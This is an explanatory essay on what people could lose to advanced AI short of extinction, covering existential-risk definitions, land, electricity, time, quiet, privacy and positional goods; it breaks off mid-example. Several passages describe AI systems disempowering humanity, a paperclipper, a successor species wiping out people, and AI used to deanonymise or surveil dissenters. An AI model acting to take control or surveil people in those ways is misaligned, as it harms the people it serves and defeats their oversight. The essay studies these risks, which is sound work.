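# What people could lose to advanced AI short of extinction, and how those losses are weighed against existential risk

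## Extinction, lock-in and the losses that fall short of them

Most writing about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) concerns human extinction, or a takeover that people could never undo. A smaller literature concerns what people could lose even if they survive: privacy, quiet, room to live in, time to act at a human pace, and goods that only a few can have. People who agree about what AI will do can still disagree about how much those losses matter compared with extinction, because the answer depends on ethics as well as forecasting.

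A hypothetical woman of sixty lives through the arrival of machines that are far better than any human at nearly all mental work. A machine-designed drug for the heart disease that killed her father keeps her in excellent health, and her income is secure. But devices in her flat, street and clinic record nearly everything she does, and software interprets all of it. Machines talk to her from morning to night. AI systems negotiate the rules of her pension, building and city with one another and change them several times a month, so by the time she has read one proposal, a newer one has replaced it. She can still vote, but what she votes on usually changes before the votes are counted.

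The case is invented, but its parts come from real forecasts. On the pace of change, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes companies giving up decisions in small, sensible steps, each of which saves time or money, until people are "passengers in an autonomous economy". On quiet, Imagining the Digital Future's *Motors stole silence from our world* predicts that people will give up solitude much as they gave up darkness once they had electric light, because they prefer the alternative. This complicates the woman's case, because if nobody forces her to talk to the machines, she may have traded her quiet away rather than lost it.

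### The basic terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky defined the term for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, intending it to be broader than superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019), Muehlhauser reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. A popular product or a boom in one industry falls far short of an industrial revolution.

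*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses "human extinction" in the strict sense that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A disaster that killed billions but left some people alive would not be extinction. An existential catastrophe is extinction or another event that permanently and drastically limits what humanity could become, and an existential risk is the risk of such a catastrophe.

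Lock-in is a state in which values, institutions or a distribution of power become effectively permanent. Social scientists use the word more loosely. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) applies it to any choice that becomes hard to reverse once sunk costs and organisational routines have built up around it. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in as a change after which an observer who was notably uncertain about how some feature of the world would turn out in the long run sees far fewer possibilities. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) calls this the best definition available, but acknowledges that the boundary is unclear because nobody has specified how large the drop in uncertainty must be.

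A non-extinction loss is the loss of something people value in a future where humanity survives. Some of these losses are also existential catastrophes, and much of the disagreement about the woman's world comes from this overlap.

### Catastrophes with survivors

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of existential risk in 2002 and never limited it to extinction. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) sorts existential risks into four classes, and people can survive in three of them. The classes are defined in terms of "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable.

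- In human extinction, humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never gets there.
- In flawed realization, humanity gets there in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed".
- In subsequent ruination, humanity gets there with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

Some of these futures would not feel like catastrophes to the people in them. In one form of permanent stagnation, technology levels off somewhat above where it is today, perhaps because a stable world government blocks further change. Every generation could live a little better than people do now, but Bostrom would still class the outcome with extinction because humanity would have missed a far greater future.

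The woman's world, if it is a catastrophe at all, is most likely a flawed realization. Bostrom calls such a future "irremediably" flawed because nobody could feasibly fix it later, and "dismally" flawed because humanity achieves only a small part of the value it could have achieved. His examples include a rich civilisation of machines that feel nothing, and vast numbers of very happy minds whose world lacks some other crucial ingredient. Deciding whether privacy and a say over the pace of change are ingredients of that kind takes a value judgment, as Bostrom accepts. Anyone who calls her comfortable world an existential catastrophe has to make the strong claim that what she lost, such as quiet, carried most of the value of the future.

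Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, tries to make the border more exact. She counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it destroys more than some large fraction of the expected future value that immediate, painless human extinction would destroy. She suggests 90% for the fraction and adds that 50% would also be reasonable. A change that destroyed 60% of that value would therefore be an existential catastrophe under the 50% threshold but not under the 90% one.

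Permanence is as hard to determine as size. In a case Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship uses AI to take over the world and make its rule unbreakable, but only the inner circle knows that a revolt can't succeed. Everyone else rationally keeps hoping for one, unable to tell that the catastrophe has already happened. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against the opposite error of treating a loss as permanent without enough evidence. People often delegate decisions and later take them back, so heavy dependence on AI does not prove that humanity has lost control for good, and neither does a failure to recover by a particular date. They ask for separate evidence that humanity has no realistic way to regain control. With that evidence, they count the loss as existential even if people stay healthy and prosperous.

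*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (Nesov, 2025) describes the hardest case for any of these definitions. Nesov expects AI systems to let humanity survive with a good standard of living but to keep almost all of the roughly four billion reachable galaxies. If the value of the future grows with the resources humanity controls, this outcome is about as bad as extinction, because nearly all of that value is lost. If what matters is how life goes for people on Earth, it is hard to say what they have lost, at least for the first few million years.

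### Sorting the losses

The label "existential" leaves much unspecified, so it helps to describe a loss by three things: how much value each person loses, how many people lose it, and whether anyone can reverse it. Bostrom's grid has two dimensions. Scope runs from one person to all future generations, and severity runs from "imperceptible" through "endurable" to "crushing". A crushing loss need not be fatal, and in the 2002 version, *Existential Risks*, he lists a lifetime prison sentence beside death. Both scales partly include permanence, but for losses short of extinction it is clearer to treat permanence separately.

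*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) similarly places risks on a scale, from harms to individuals and localities, through catastrophes that affect around a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, to existential outcomes from which recovery is impossible. The table's examples of leaked data, biased lending, car crashes, mass unemployment and permanent dictatorship come from this survey; the others are illustrations.

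| Loss to each person | People affected | Reversible? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Few | Yes | Delivery drones spoil the quiet of one street until the council reroutes them |
| Small | Few | No | An AI system leaks one man's private letters |
| Large | Few | Yes | A biased lending system denies a family a mortgage, and the bank later corrects it |
| Large | Few | No | A driverless car kills a pedestrian |
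| Small | Many | Yes | Talkative devices interrupt everyone, and everyone can switch them off |
| Small | Many | No | AI works out who wrote most of the anonymous letters and posts of the past |
| Large | Many | Yes | Automation puts hundreds of millions out of work, and economies later recover |
| Large | Many | No | A regime that nobody can remove takes over the world |

Only the losses in the bottom row could be existential catastrophes, and not all of them are, because "many" might mean everyone alive today or every generation to come. Some losses are hard to place. Grey and Segerie describe "ikigai risks", named after the Japanese word for a purpose in life, in which people are safe and comfortable but AI outperforms them at everything that used to give their lives meaning. That loss could be small or crushing, depending on whether people find other purposes.

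A loss can also move from one row to another. The woman's lack of privacy might be a nuisance under a government she can vote out, but the same data can help a bad government stay in power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that AI could search vast amounts of such data for dissenters.

### What "doom" bundles together

Public argument about AI mostly skips such distinctions and asks for one number, "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends in disaster. John David Pressman, in the essay "Varieties of Doom" (2025), explains why he stopped giving his. He used to say 12% in private, but the figure matched no particular belief, because "doom" covers several outcomes that differ morally. He separates seven:

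1. Existential ennui: machines satisfy every human desire, social ones included, better than other people can, and people have to live with their own inferiority.
2. "Not Getting Immortalist Luxury Gay Space Communism", his joking name for a disappointment: the unhurried life without death that enthusiasts hoped for never comes, and people may get bare subsistence instead.
3. Human stock expended as cannon fodder faster than replacement: autonomous weapons kill people in long wars while birth rates fall, and states would rather invest in machines than in more humans.
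4. An AI successor species wipes humanity out and builds a civilisation of its own.
5. The "paperclipper": an AI with a worthless goal, such as making paperclips, turns everything into the means to it.
6. Recipes for ruin: someone finds a technology, most plausibly a biological one, that can destroy civilisation.
7. Large-finite damnation: people survive and AI tortures them.

The list runs roughly from mild to terrible, though not strictly in order of badness. Pressman calls some of the outcomes less bad than death and others worse. He lists "recipes for ruin" after the paperclipper as a distinct threat, and thinks it far more likely. He considers the third outcome the most likely overall, and even there he expects something short of extinction. After cars and tractors replaced horses, their number in the United States fell from about 26.5 million around 1920 to 6.7 million in 2023, a quarter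 of the peak. An equal proportional fall would return the country's human population to its 1906 level.

Pressman ranks the worst outcomes by asking which of two buttons he would press. One carries a 15% chance of killing 95% of people and leaving the survivors without industry for the rest of history. The other carries a 10% chance of killing everyone, after which a successor species fills the universe with a future worth 70% of the one humans would have made. He presses the second if he would recognise the successors as something like people, and the first if they would be paperclippers. In his ranking, then, human extinction can be better or worse than a collapse with survivors, depending on what follows it. Pressman knows this will seem strange to someone who cares mainly about the people now alive, because his argument depends on the enormous number of lives that come later.

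His estimate that the paperclipper has a probability below 1% is weaker than it looks. He lists six traits that would make successors valuable, such as consciousness, care for one another and a capacity for boredom, and gives each a probability. He then multiplies the chances that each trait is absent and gets about four in ten million, which he calls a little extreme. But this is the chance that all six are missing, and it assumes the traits are independent. On the same numbers, the chance that at least one is missing is about 54%. If one missing trait is enough to spoil a future, as in some of Bostrom's flawed realizations, a ruined future is more likely than not.

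### Weighing a likely loss against an unlikely disaster

Many writers compare outcomes that differ in badness and likelihood by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and a future with nothing lost is worth 100. AI brings a 5% chance of extinction and a 95% chance of a world like the woman's, worth 90. The expected value is 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 90, or 85.5. Removing the risk of extinction would raise it to 90, a gain of 4.5. Restoring everything the survivors lost would raise it to 95, a gain of 9.5, so on these invented numbers the lesser losses deserve more effort. But if her world is worth 99, preventing extinction gains 4.95 and restoring the losses only 0.95. The result depends mostly on how far below 100 her life falls, and on whether one scale can measure both her lost quiet and the deaths of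 everyone.

Some people think they could survive advanced AI and still lose most of what they value. One commenter on *The Other Side of the Tidal Wave*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers a "good" ending in which machines slowly commoditise every human skill worse in many ways than sudden death. Others expect people to tolerate the losses, or AI to make up for them. Those who put extinction above every lesser loss often rely on Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Forethought and others reply that the quality of the surviving future matters as much as survival. These groups disagree about whether the losses would last and whether a replacement, such as a tireless AI companion for a lost circle of friends, would make up for them. They also disagree about whose interests to count. Longtermists make improving the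 very long-term future a key moral priority, while on a person-affecting view an outcome is worse only if it is worse for particular people, often those who already exist. Finally, they disagree about what most people would choose, which surveys can begin to check.

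## Physical space, time, quiet and privacy

The economist Herbert Simon observed that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so a society with more information has less attention to spare. In *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI*, Kirgis (2026) extends this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental work a human can, and asks what each new abundance consumes. The internet made people easy to find and profile, so privacy grew scarce. AI agents let one person do what used to take a team, so people have less reason to work together.

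This method helps identify losses but measures them poorly, and Kirgis gives no figures. Some goods, such as soap, have also become cheap without any known loss of something else people value. But the method works well for land, time, quiet and privacy, because in each case one can name what cheap machine labour uses up.

### Physical space

Physical space is room to live, farm and walk in, along with the energy that makes it usable. The Earth has about 1.8 hectares of land per person, including deserts and ice.

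Land mostly goes to whoever can pay most for it. Suppose an acre beside a power line would earn its owner $5,000 a year from housing and $50,000 from computers. The owner would choose computers, and the price of similar acres nearby would rise towards what computer companies can pay. At this stage, the loss falls on home buyers and farmers in a few districts. If AI then takes over most paid work, land used by machines earns even more, and people who lived on wages have less money to bid for land. People who own land or shares might become much richer, but those who own neither would depend on the state or other people's generosity for a place to live.

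Data-centre developers in the United States are already bidding against other buyers for land. Buyers spent about $6 billion on land for future data centres in the first half of 2026, 79% more than a year earlier, and data centres took 27% of the land going into new development, more than any use except apartments. These figures are from the property firm Avison Young, as reported by the Chinese financial news service 财联社 in *美国AI算力基建掀起“土地争夺战”地方反对情绪持续升温* (2026). In Loudoun County, Virginia, a developer offered about $4.4 million an acre in March, 35 times the previous year's local median. That multiple probably overstates the general pressure on land prices, because the median includes land without the reliable power supply that developers pay for. Still, Pro Builder's *How Data Centers Are Impacting Housing Supply* (2026) reports that data-centre companies are far outbidding home builders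 in many markets.

Selling farmland for a data centre can also raise land prices far away. Arkansas Farm Bureau's *Balancing Data Center Growth with American Agriculture* describes how a farmer who sells to a developer can defer capital gains tax by buying farmland elsewhere, which brings the developer's money into another county's land market. In RFD-TV's *Data Centers Bring Growth Pressures to Farm Country*, the American Farm Bureau Federation warns that developed farmland rarely returns to farming.

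Data centres take up very little of the land in the United States. Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana, one of the largest AI data centres in operation, covers 1,200 acres, according to AgriNews' *Balancing act* (2026). *AI Data Centers Are Replacing Farms, Forests, and Desert* (Davis, 2026) summarises a *Washington Post* count of nearly 100 very large American data centres in operation, 120 under construction and 460 planned. If all of them were as big as Project Rainier, they would cover about 816,000 acres. That would equal less than 0.1% of American farmland, which USDA's *Farms and Land in Farms 2025 Summary* (2026) puts at 873.95 million acres, and about a third of the farmland the country lost, for all reasons, in 2025.

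This count leaves out the power lines, gas plants and solar farms that data centres need, which *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) treats as indirect land use. Even so, the count supports an objection in *Data Centers* (2026), a paper that focuses on Brazil, that critics would have to show data centres do proportionally more harm than hospitals, universities and factories, which also occupy land. Critics can't yet show this nationally. They have a better case in particular places, since developers put about 60% of the 93 large sites in the *Post*'s analysis on farmland, forest, shrubland or other undeveloped land.

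Electricity is the tighter limit for now. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh used worldwide, a total from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. The agency projected 950 TWh for data centres in 2030, and Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports a newer scenario of roughly 1,000 TWh. In Britain, 140 proposed schemes could together need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Developers will abandon some of those schemes, as the IEA expects of projects generally.

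The case for worrying about space therefore rests on growth, since a small share can grow quickly. The IEA projects that data centres' electricity use will double in about five years. Six doublings would take it from 485 TWh to about 31,000 TWh, more than the whole world used in 2025. At five years per doubling, that would take until 2055. If AI-run factories could build power plants and more factories fast enough to cut the doubling time to a year, it would take six years. Nothing like that is happening yet, and the IEA thinks shortages of grid connections, gas turbines and memory chips make the faster scenarios less likely in the near term.

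Settling space is the obvious way to get more room, and in the very long run there is plenty. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* names only three lasting constraints on a superintelligence: the available matter, the speed of light and the accelerating expansion of the universe. But the nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light years away, so a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light needs 42 years to reach it. A civilisation that spreads at a constant speed *v* can reach at most a sphere of radius *vt* after *t* years, so the resources within its reach grow roughly with *t*³. An economy that keeps doubling at a steady rate eventually grows faster than that. Between year 100 and year 200, the sphere becomes eight times larger, while an economy that doubles every ten years becomes about a thousand times larger.

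Moving people off the planet would help even less. The world's population grows by about 70 million a year, so around 190,000 people would have to leave every day just to cancel that growth. Machines tolerate vacuum and radiation much better than people do, so it would make more sense to send the machines away and keep the Earth for humans. The machines' owners will do that only if keeping them on Earth costs more than moving them, or if someone with enough power insists.

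Some resistance to data-centre construction now comes from state and local governments. 财联社 reports that by July 2026, legislators in 38 US states had put forward more than 120 proposals to pause construction. The campaign group Food & Water Watch reports in *The AI Data Center Boom Is Coming for Farmers* that residents of Montour County, Pennsylvania, persuaded the commissioners to reject the rezoning of 800 acres, and that a Kentucky farmer turned down $8 million for his land. But a developer refused in one place can build nearby. Tom's Hardware's *Ex-farm bureau chief invites AI data center developers to buy his land* describes a former farm bureau chief who offered to sell because he argues that a blocked project will simply move to a willing neighbour. National rules would prevent such moves within a single country.

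Advanced AI could also free up land. Farming uses far more land than computing, so a cheap way of making food without fields would free more land than data centres are likely to occupy in the coming decades. *The Park Ranger Scenario*, a piece of fiction on LessWrong, imagines a healthy 81-year-old narrator in a forest that is quieter than it was in the narrator's childhood and has wolves again. People in the story have plenty of room but no control over their world. The outcome for land therefore depends less on how productive AI becomes than on who decides how to use the gains.

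### Temporal space

Temporal space is enough time to live, decide and respond at a human pace while much faster machines act. To describe what losing it would feel like, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for the scenario *AI 2027*, imagines billions and then trillions of AI systems that think and act at least 100 times as fast as humans. He compares an ordinary person in that world to someone who lives in England from 1520 to 2020 but experiences time 100 times more slowly than everyone else, so that five centuries feel like five years.

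In the first year, Henry VIII breaks with Rome in February. Mary burns Protestants in May, and Elizabeth reverses the country's religion again before the month ends. Yet daily life in December is the same as in January, with candles, horses and letters. In the fourth year, in Kokotajlo's words, "the world breaks". Railways appear in January and the telegraph in March. Darwin publishes in May, electric light arrives in August, and in December several of the person's friends die in the Great War. On the same scale, the Second World War would last about three weeks in the fifth year.

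About twenty generations shared the changes of the real five centuries, so nobody had to absorb them all, and each generation grew up with things that had astonished its parents. *A personal letter on transformative AI* (2026) uses a similar comparison and stresses that people living through the compressed version would not have centuries to adapt. A person can learn one new way of life at forty, but learning a new one every few months is a different kind of demand, even if each is better than the last.

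The right-hand column shows each human interval multiplied by 100. That ratio is the top of the range given by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who has predicted that powerful models will work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

| Human interval | Machine time at 10 times human speed | Machine time at 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hours' sleep | 3.3 days | 33 days |
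| One day | 10 days | 100 days |
| 30-day public consultation | 10 months | 8.2 years |
| Four-year term of office | 40 years | 400 years |

Giving both sides the same time in a public consultation favours a developer whose AI systems work much faster than residents. If a council publishes a plan and allows 30 days for comments, AI systems working 100 times faster than people would have the equivalent of 3,000 days, more than eight years, to answer every objection, redraft the plan and prepare three other routes to the same result. In the same month, a resident with a job might read the plan over a few evenings.

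This calculation assumes that a single train of thought runs 100 times faster. A million copies at ordinary speed can also do a lot of work in a day, but they can't do 100 days of work in which every step depends on the one before. The calculation also assumes that machines can act without waiting for a person to approve each step. Kokotajlo's picture makes the stronger assumption that history speeds up as much as thinking does.

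That is the most doubtful part. Suppose thinking takes up a fraction *p* of the time that an advance needs, and AI makes the thinking 100 times faster. The rest is waiting for cells to grow, concrete to set or trials to finish, and it goes at the old speed. The whole process then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/100).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If thinking used to take half the time, everything goes only about twice as fast. If it took 90%, everything goes about nine times as fast, and Kokotajlo's five centuries would take about 55 years. Even at 99%, everything goes only about 50 times as fast. *A personal letter on transformative AI* lists the likely bottlenecks as slow physical experiments, messy real-world problems, and delays in institutions, regulation and adoption.

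Others expect slower change. *Lab vs. Life* sets out the view of AI as "normal technology", which holds that its effects will take decades because companies have to turn inventions into products, and people and firms then have to adopt them. The economist Tyler Cowen takes a position somewhere in between in *Human life in a post-AGI world*. He compares strong AI with a change that began in the nineteenth century and took about 40 years, and expects society to absorb AI faster than that but not in "a year or two". He still predicts a kind of exhaustion, because so much will be at stake in people's lives.

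AI could loosen some of these brakes by running thousands of experiments at once, replacing others with simulations, and directing robots that work all night. Much of what governs a person's life, such as contracts, prices, software, benefit rules and news, consists of words and code, which machines can rewrite as fast as they can compute. So pension rules might change every week even if bridges took as long to build as ever. On this view, temporal space would shrink in law, finance and administration before it shrank in people's physical surroundings.

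Slow institutions are also hard to count on as a brake, because anyone who wants the benefits of AI sooner has a reason to speed them up. A 30-day consultation gives residents time to respond, but it also delays the developer. When firms or countries are competing, the pressure to shorten it grows as the machines get faster.

The evidence so far shows that institutions are under strain but people still make the decisions. The IEA reports that the capacity of the most advanced AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months, that applications for new sites are stretching planning systems, and that power grids, which take longer to build, are struggling to keep up. This strain comes from how fast humans are building for AI, and is weak evidence of what machines thinking 100 times faster would do. *A personal letter on transformative AI* notes that, as of March 2026, AI had not transformed the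 world or automated that many jobs.

Rules can protect human time directly. US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls by 7%, partly to give people time to think. A legislature could limit how often a pension rule may change, or require longer consultations on proposals drafted by machines. AI assistants could read every draft and object on a resident's behalf. This might protect the resident's interests very well, but it would do little for temporal space, because the resident would learn the result after the assistants had settled it.

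The harder problem is that whoever slows down may lose to someone who doesn't. In *Import AI 458*, Jack Clark (2026) writes that slowing AI development to give people more time would probably be good if anyone could do it well. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which is itself in the race, sees companies and countries competing at "breakneck speed" with no coordinated global slowdown. One city's planning office can easily pause to think, but slowing AI development as a whole requires an agreement among rivals, each of which gains by leaving it.

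### Quiet

Noise, solitude and demands on attention should be considered separately because AI affects them differently, and some are much easier to protect than others. A person can live in a silent house and never be alone, or walk alone in a forest while getting forty phone messages an hour.

People who live near data centres can lose quiet. Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which fans and chillers must remove day and night. In 2022, residents of Great Oak, a neighbourhood in Manassas, Virginia, began complaining about a constant hum from the cooling equipment of nearby Amazon data centres. Where grid connections are slow, on-site generators add to the noise. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of gas-fired power on data-centre sites by 2030, mostly in the United States, and calculates that reliable supply requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the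 computers need.

Complaints from one neighbourhood don't show how many people live within earshot. The remedies for the noise are well known. In the open air, sound from a compact source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so moving a building from 200 metres away to 800 cuts the noise by about 12 decibels. Quieter fans and acoustic barriers also help, although low hums pass through walls more easily than high-pitched sounds. A council can prevent most of the loss of quiet by setting a strict limit at the property line, measuring low frequencies and enforcing the limit at night. Noise from delivery drones is harder to control because they move.

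Councils tend to act after the noise has arrived, when people may have stopped noticing it. Saffo (2026), the forecaster whose essay for Imagining the Digital Future compared solitude with darkness, describes a similar pattern in the history of engines. Motors brought freedom and convenience, but they also spread a low hum almost everywhere. Birds changed their songs to be heard over it, and ships drowned out the calls of whales. Saffo argues that nobody weighs the benefits against the loss because the benefits arrive at once and the loss is gradual.

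Saffo expects solitude to go the same way, and some of the habits this would require have already formed. In a 2025 survey of American teenagers by Common Sense Media, a group that studies children and technology, 72% had used an AI companion at least once and about half used one regularly. Kirgis points out that a chatbot answers every message, so the user can hardly ever have the last word. Kirgis also thinks people learn and make art partly by thinking about a problem while nobody responds, and that instant answers take this away.

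These surveys measure use, and a teenager who talks to an AI companion for ten minutes may still spend hours alone. Saffo's comparison of solitude to darkness is also inexact. A person who puts the AI away is alone at once, but a household that turns off its lamps still can't see the stars if the city around it keeps its lights on. Solitude is therefore easier to protect than darkness, as long as people can still put the AI away. That becomes harder if employers, clinics and schools deal with people only through talking agents, or if friends come to expect an instant reply because everyone's assistant can give one. The loss would then be partly collective, and individuals couldn't prevent it by willpower alone.

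AI increases the demands on people's attention by making messages much easier to produce. Writing a letter used to take longer than reading it, which limited how many letters anyone received. A sender with AI can now produce a million personal letters cheaply, but each one still takes a minute to read. Kirgis points out that readers also used to rely on style as a quick sign of substance, as when bad grammar gave away a fraudulent email. When every message is fluent, readers have to examine the content, so each message needs more attention, in addition to there being more of them.

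Filters can keep a flood of machine-made content from reaching people. The streaming service Deezer reported in November 2025 that it was receiving more than 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about a third of all new tracks. Deezer identifies these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, and they made up only about 0.5% of what people played. Email users have had spam filters for decades, and an AI assistant could screen calls, messages and official letters in the same way. Senders would use AI to get past it, so a small charge for each message from a stranger might work better, because it would limit messages as the effort of writing once did.

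A good filter needs a lot of information about its user. To decide which of forty messages justify interrupting the user, it has to read all forty, and it works better with details of the user's health, debts and quarrels. People may give up privacy for quiet without noticing.

### Privacy

Privacy is a person's control over what others know about them. Laws protect some of it, but for most of history people had more protection from the amount of labour surveillance required. Following one person through 16 waking hours a day takes 112 hours a week, or nearly three full-time jobs, so close surveillance of a million people would need about 2.8 million watchers. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers for a population of 16 million. Even the Stasi had to choose whom to watch closely, and everyone else kept some privacy because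 nobody had time to watch them.

Cheap machine labour removes that protection. Phones, cameras, cars and payment systems often already produce the recordings for other reasons. Software can transcribe them, link those that concern the same person, and answer questions about the result. A person who talked without stopping for 16 hours would produce about 144,000 words, or nearly 200,000 tokens, the word fragments by which companies price the use of AI models. At an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, a model could read the transcript for about 20 cents. Reading the transcripts of a million such people would cost $200,000 a day, and would not require human watchers, who need salaries and might refuse to take part.

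Energy use would not prevent AI monitoring either. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. It also estimates that replacing every conventional internet search in the world with a simple AI text query would use under 4 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres use now. Having an AI model check each search would presumably take a similar amount. Analysing video takes much more, so for now some images may go unmonitored even where text is monitored.

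Kirgis describes the last time people made this exchange, when advertising let companies learn about them and they gave up the chance to be forgotten in return for cheap goods. Advertisers mostly wanted to know what someone would buy, but a general-purpose model can search for anything its operator asks about, including dissenters, a use Forethought warned of.

AI can also infer things a person never disclosed. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich had language models infer the location, income, sex and other traits of real Reddit users from their comments. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. In one of the paper's examples, a commenter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. The commenter had not named a city,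 and a careful person checking the comment for personal details might well have found none.

Later models can use a person's traits to identify them by name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen and colleagues had AI systems match pseudonymous online accounts to other profiles of the same people. The systems found up to 68% of the true matches, with nine in ten of their identifications correct. Older methods found almost none at that level of accuracy. The accounts had enough material to work with, so we can infer little from this figure about someone who posted only twice. But a pseudonym that a frequent poster chose in 2010 may no longer protect them because of what they wrote then, even if they are careful from now on.

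In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose users were working on a tool to monitor Western social media for discussion of Chinese politics and protests. The users claimed in their sales material that the tool sent reports to Chinese authorities, but OpenAI could not verify this. The case shows that people are trying to build and sell such tools, but it provides much less evidence of how well they work.

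Software that infers people's traits could do harm even when it is wrong, including to people with nothing to hide. Suppose it looks for a trait that one person in 1,000 has, correctly identifies 99% of those who have it, and wrongly flags 1% of those who don't. Among a million people, it would flag 990 correctly and 9,990 by mistake, so about 91% of the people under suspicion would not have the trait.

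One person's caution offers limited protection, because relatives post photographs, neighbours install cameras and friends let assistants read their messages. Stronger defences change how everyone's data is handled. Encryption and processing on a person's own device can keep a central operator from reading the data. Deleting old records prevents anyone from analysing them with a better model in ten years. Laws can also restrict what anyone may infer from data and how they may use those inferences, which matters more when harmless-looking data reveals so much. None of these measures can make exposed information secret again, so they work best if they are in place before the data accumulates.

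AI could make some searches less intrusive. An inspector who looks through a house for weapons also sees the letters on the desk and can't forget them, while a machine could report only whether it found weapons and erase everything else. Some people would accept far more surveillance on those terms, especially to guard against catastrophe. But the householder would need someone other than the machine's owner to prove that the data had been erased. In *The Park Ranger Scenario*, a drone the size of a dragonfly passes over the quiet forest, and the narrator never finds out whether it is there to check the air, count elk or do something else.

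## Exclusive goods that abundance cannot give to everyone

Quieter fans, better filters and encryption could restore some quiet and privacy to everyone, but no invention can give every family the same house on the same lake. The house is an example of an exclusive good, one whose supply can't grow enough for everyone to have it or whose value depends on others not having it. Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep others out. Bread is rival and excludable, but it isn't exclusive because bakers can make more.

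The economist Fred Hirsch wrote about such goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He divided the economy into a material part, where output keeps rising as workers become more productive, and a positional part, which covers whatever is "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or gets worse as more people use it, according to the definition reproduced in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*. A few years earlier the Club of Rome, a group of scientists and economists, had warned that growth would end in starvation and overcrowding. Hirsch thought people could prevent those disasters but could never produce enough status to go around. The Harvard Crimson's *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977) illustrates his argument with a man at a circus who stands on tiptoe for a better view, until everyone else does the same and no one sees any better than before.

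Hirsch called all these goods "positional" but never defined the term precisely. In *What is a positional good?*, Tyssedal (2025) takes him to mean scarce goods whose supply can be increased little or not at all without lowering their quality, at least in the short or medium term. They are positional because access to them depends on a person's position in the distribution of something else, usually money. Most later writers use the word more narrowly, for exclusive goods valued for the rank they give their holders over others. Tyssedal stresses that this distinction matters in practice. Someone who loves the sea and cares nothing for status still has to outbid other people for a house on the shore, so persuading everyone to stop caring about status would not end the competition.

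### What keeps a good scarce

The supply of some goods is naturally fixed. There is only one of any particular beach, and a dead painter will paint no more pictures. How much this matters depends on the substitutes, since few people would mind that a beach was full if an artificial one pleased them just as much. Some places also lose what made them attractive when more people come. Hirsch's example is the undiscovered tourist destination, which may be as beautiful as ever after the crowds arrive but is no longer undiscovered.

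Positional goods, such as being the first to climb a mountain or the best chess player in town, are scarce because only a fixed number of people can hold each rank. In a class of thirty, only three pupils can be in the top tenth, even if every pupil learns twice as much as before.

Other goods are scarce because a particular human has to make them. A machine might copy a grandmother's soup exactly, but the copy wouldn't be soup she cooked. Human attention is also limited. For everyone to get two hours a day of another person's undivided attention, people must give two hours a day on average, however productive machines become. A singer can reach millions of people through recordings and broadcasts, but she can perform in person at only a small share of their weddings.

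Many goods are scarce in more than one way. Stradivarius violins are scarce because their maker is dead, and some buyers want one partly because hardly anyone else can have one.

### Ten families and one house

Suppose ten families bid each year to rent the only house on a lake, and each would pay up to 30% of its income. The table shows the yearly incomes of five of them, in thousands of dollars. The other five each earn between $65,000 and $110,000, with no more than $10,000 of that coming from capital (shares, land, machines and other property that produces income).

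| Family | Wages now | Capital income now | Total now | If all incomes rise tenfold | If wages vanish and capital income rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 135 | 5 | 140 | 1,400 | 50 |
| Shareholder | 30 | 100 | 130 | 1,300 | 1,000 |
| Engineer | 110 | 10 | 120 | 1,200 | 100 |
| Retired couple | 0 | 60 | 60 | 600 | 600 |
| Nurse | 60 | 0 | 60 | 600 | 0 |

At present the surgeon's family would pay up to $42,000 and the shareholder's up to $39,000, so the surgeon's family gets the house for just over $39,000. If every income rises tenfold, the limits become $420,000 and $390,000. The rent rises to just over $390,000, and the surgeon's family still gets the house. The rent could rise further, to about $650,000, if families that already have everything else they want offered half their income for the lake.

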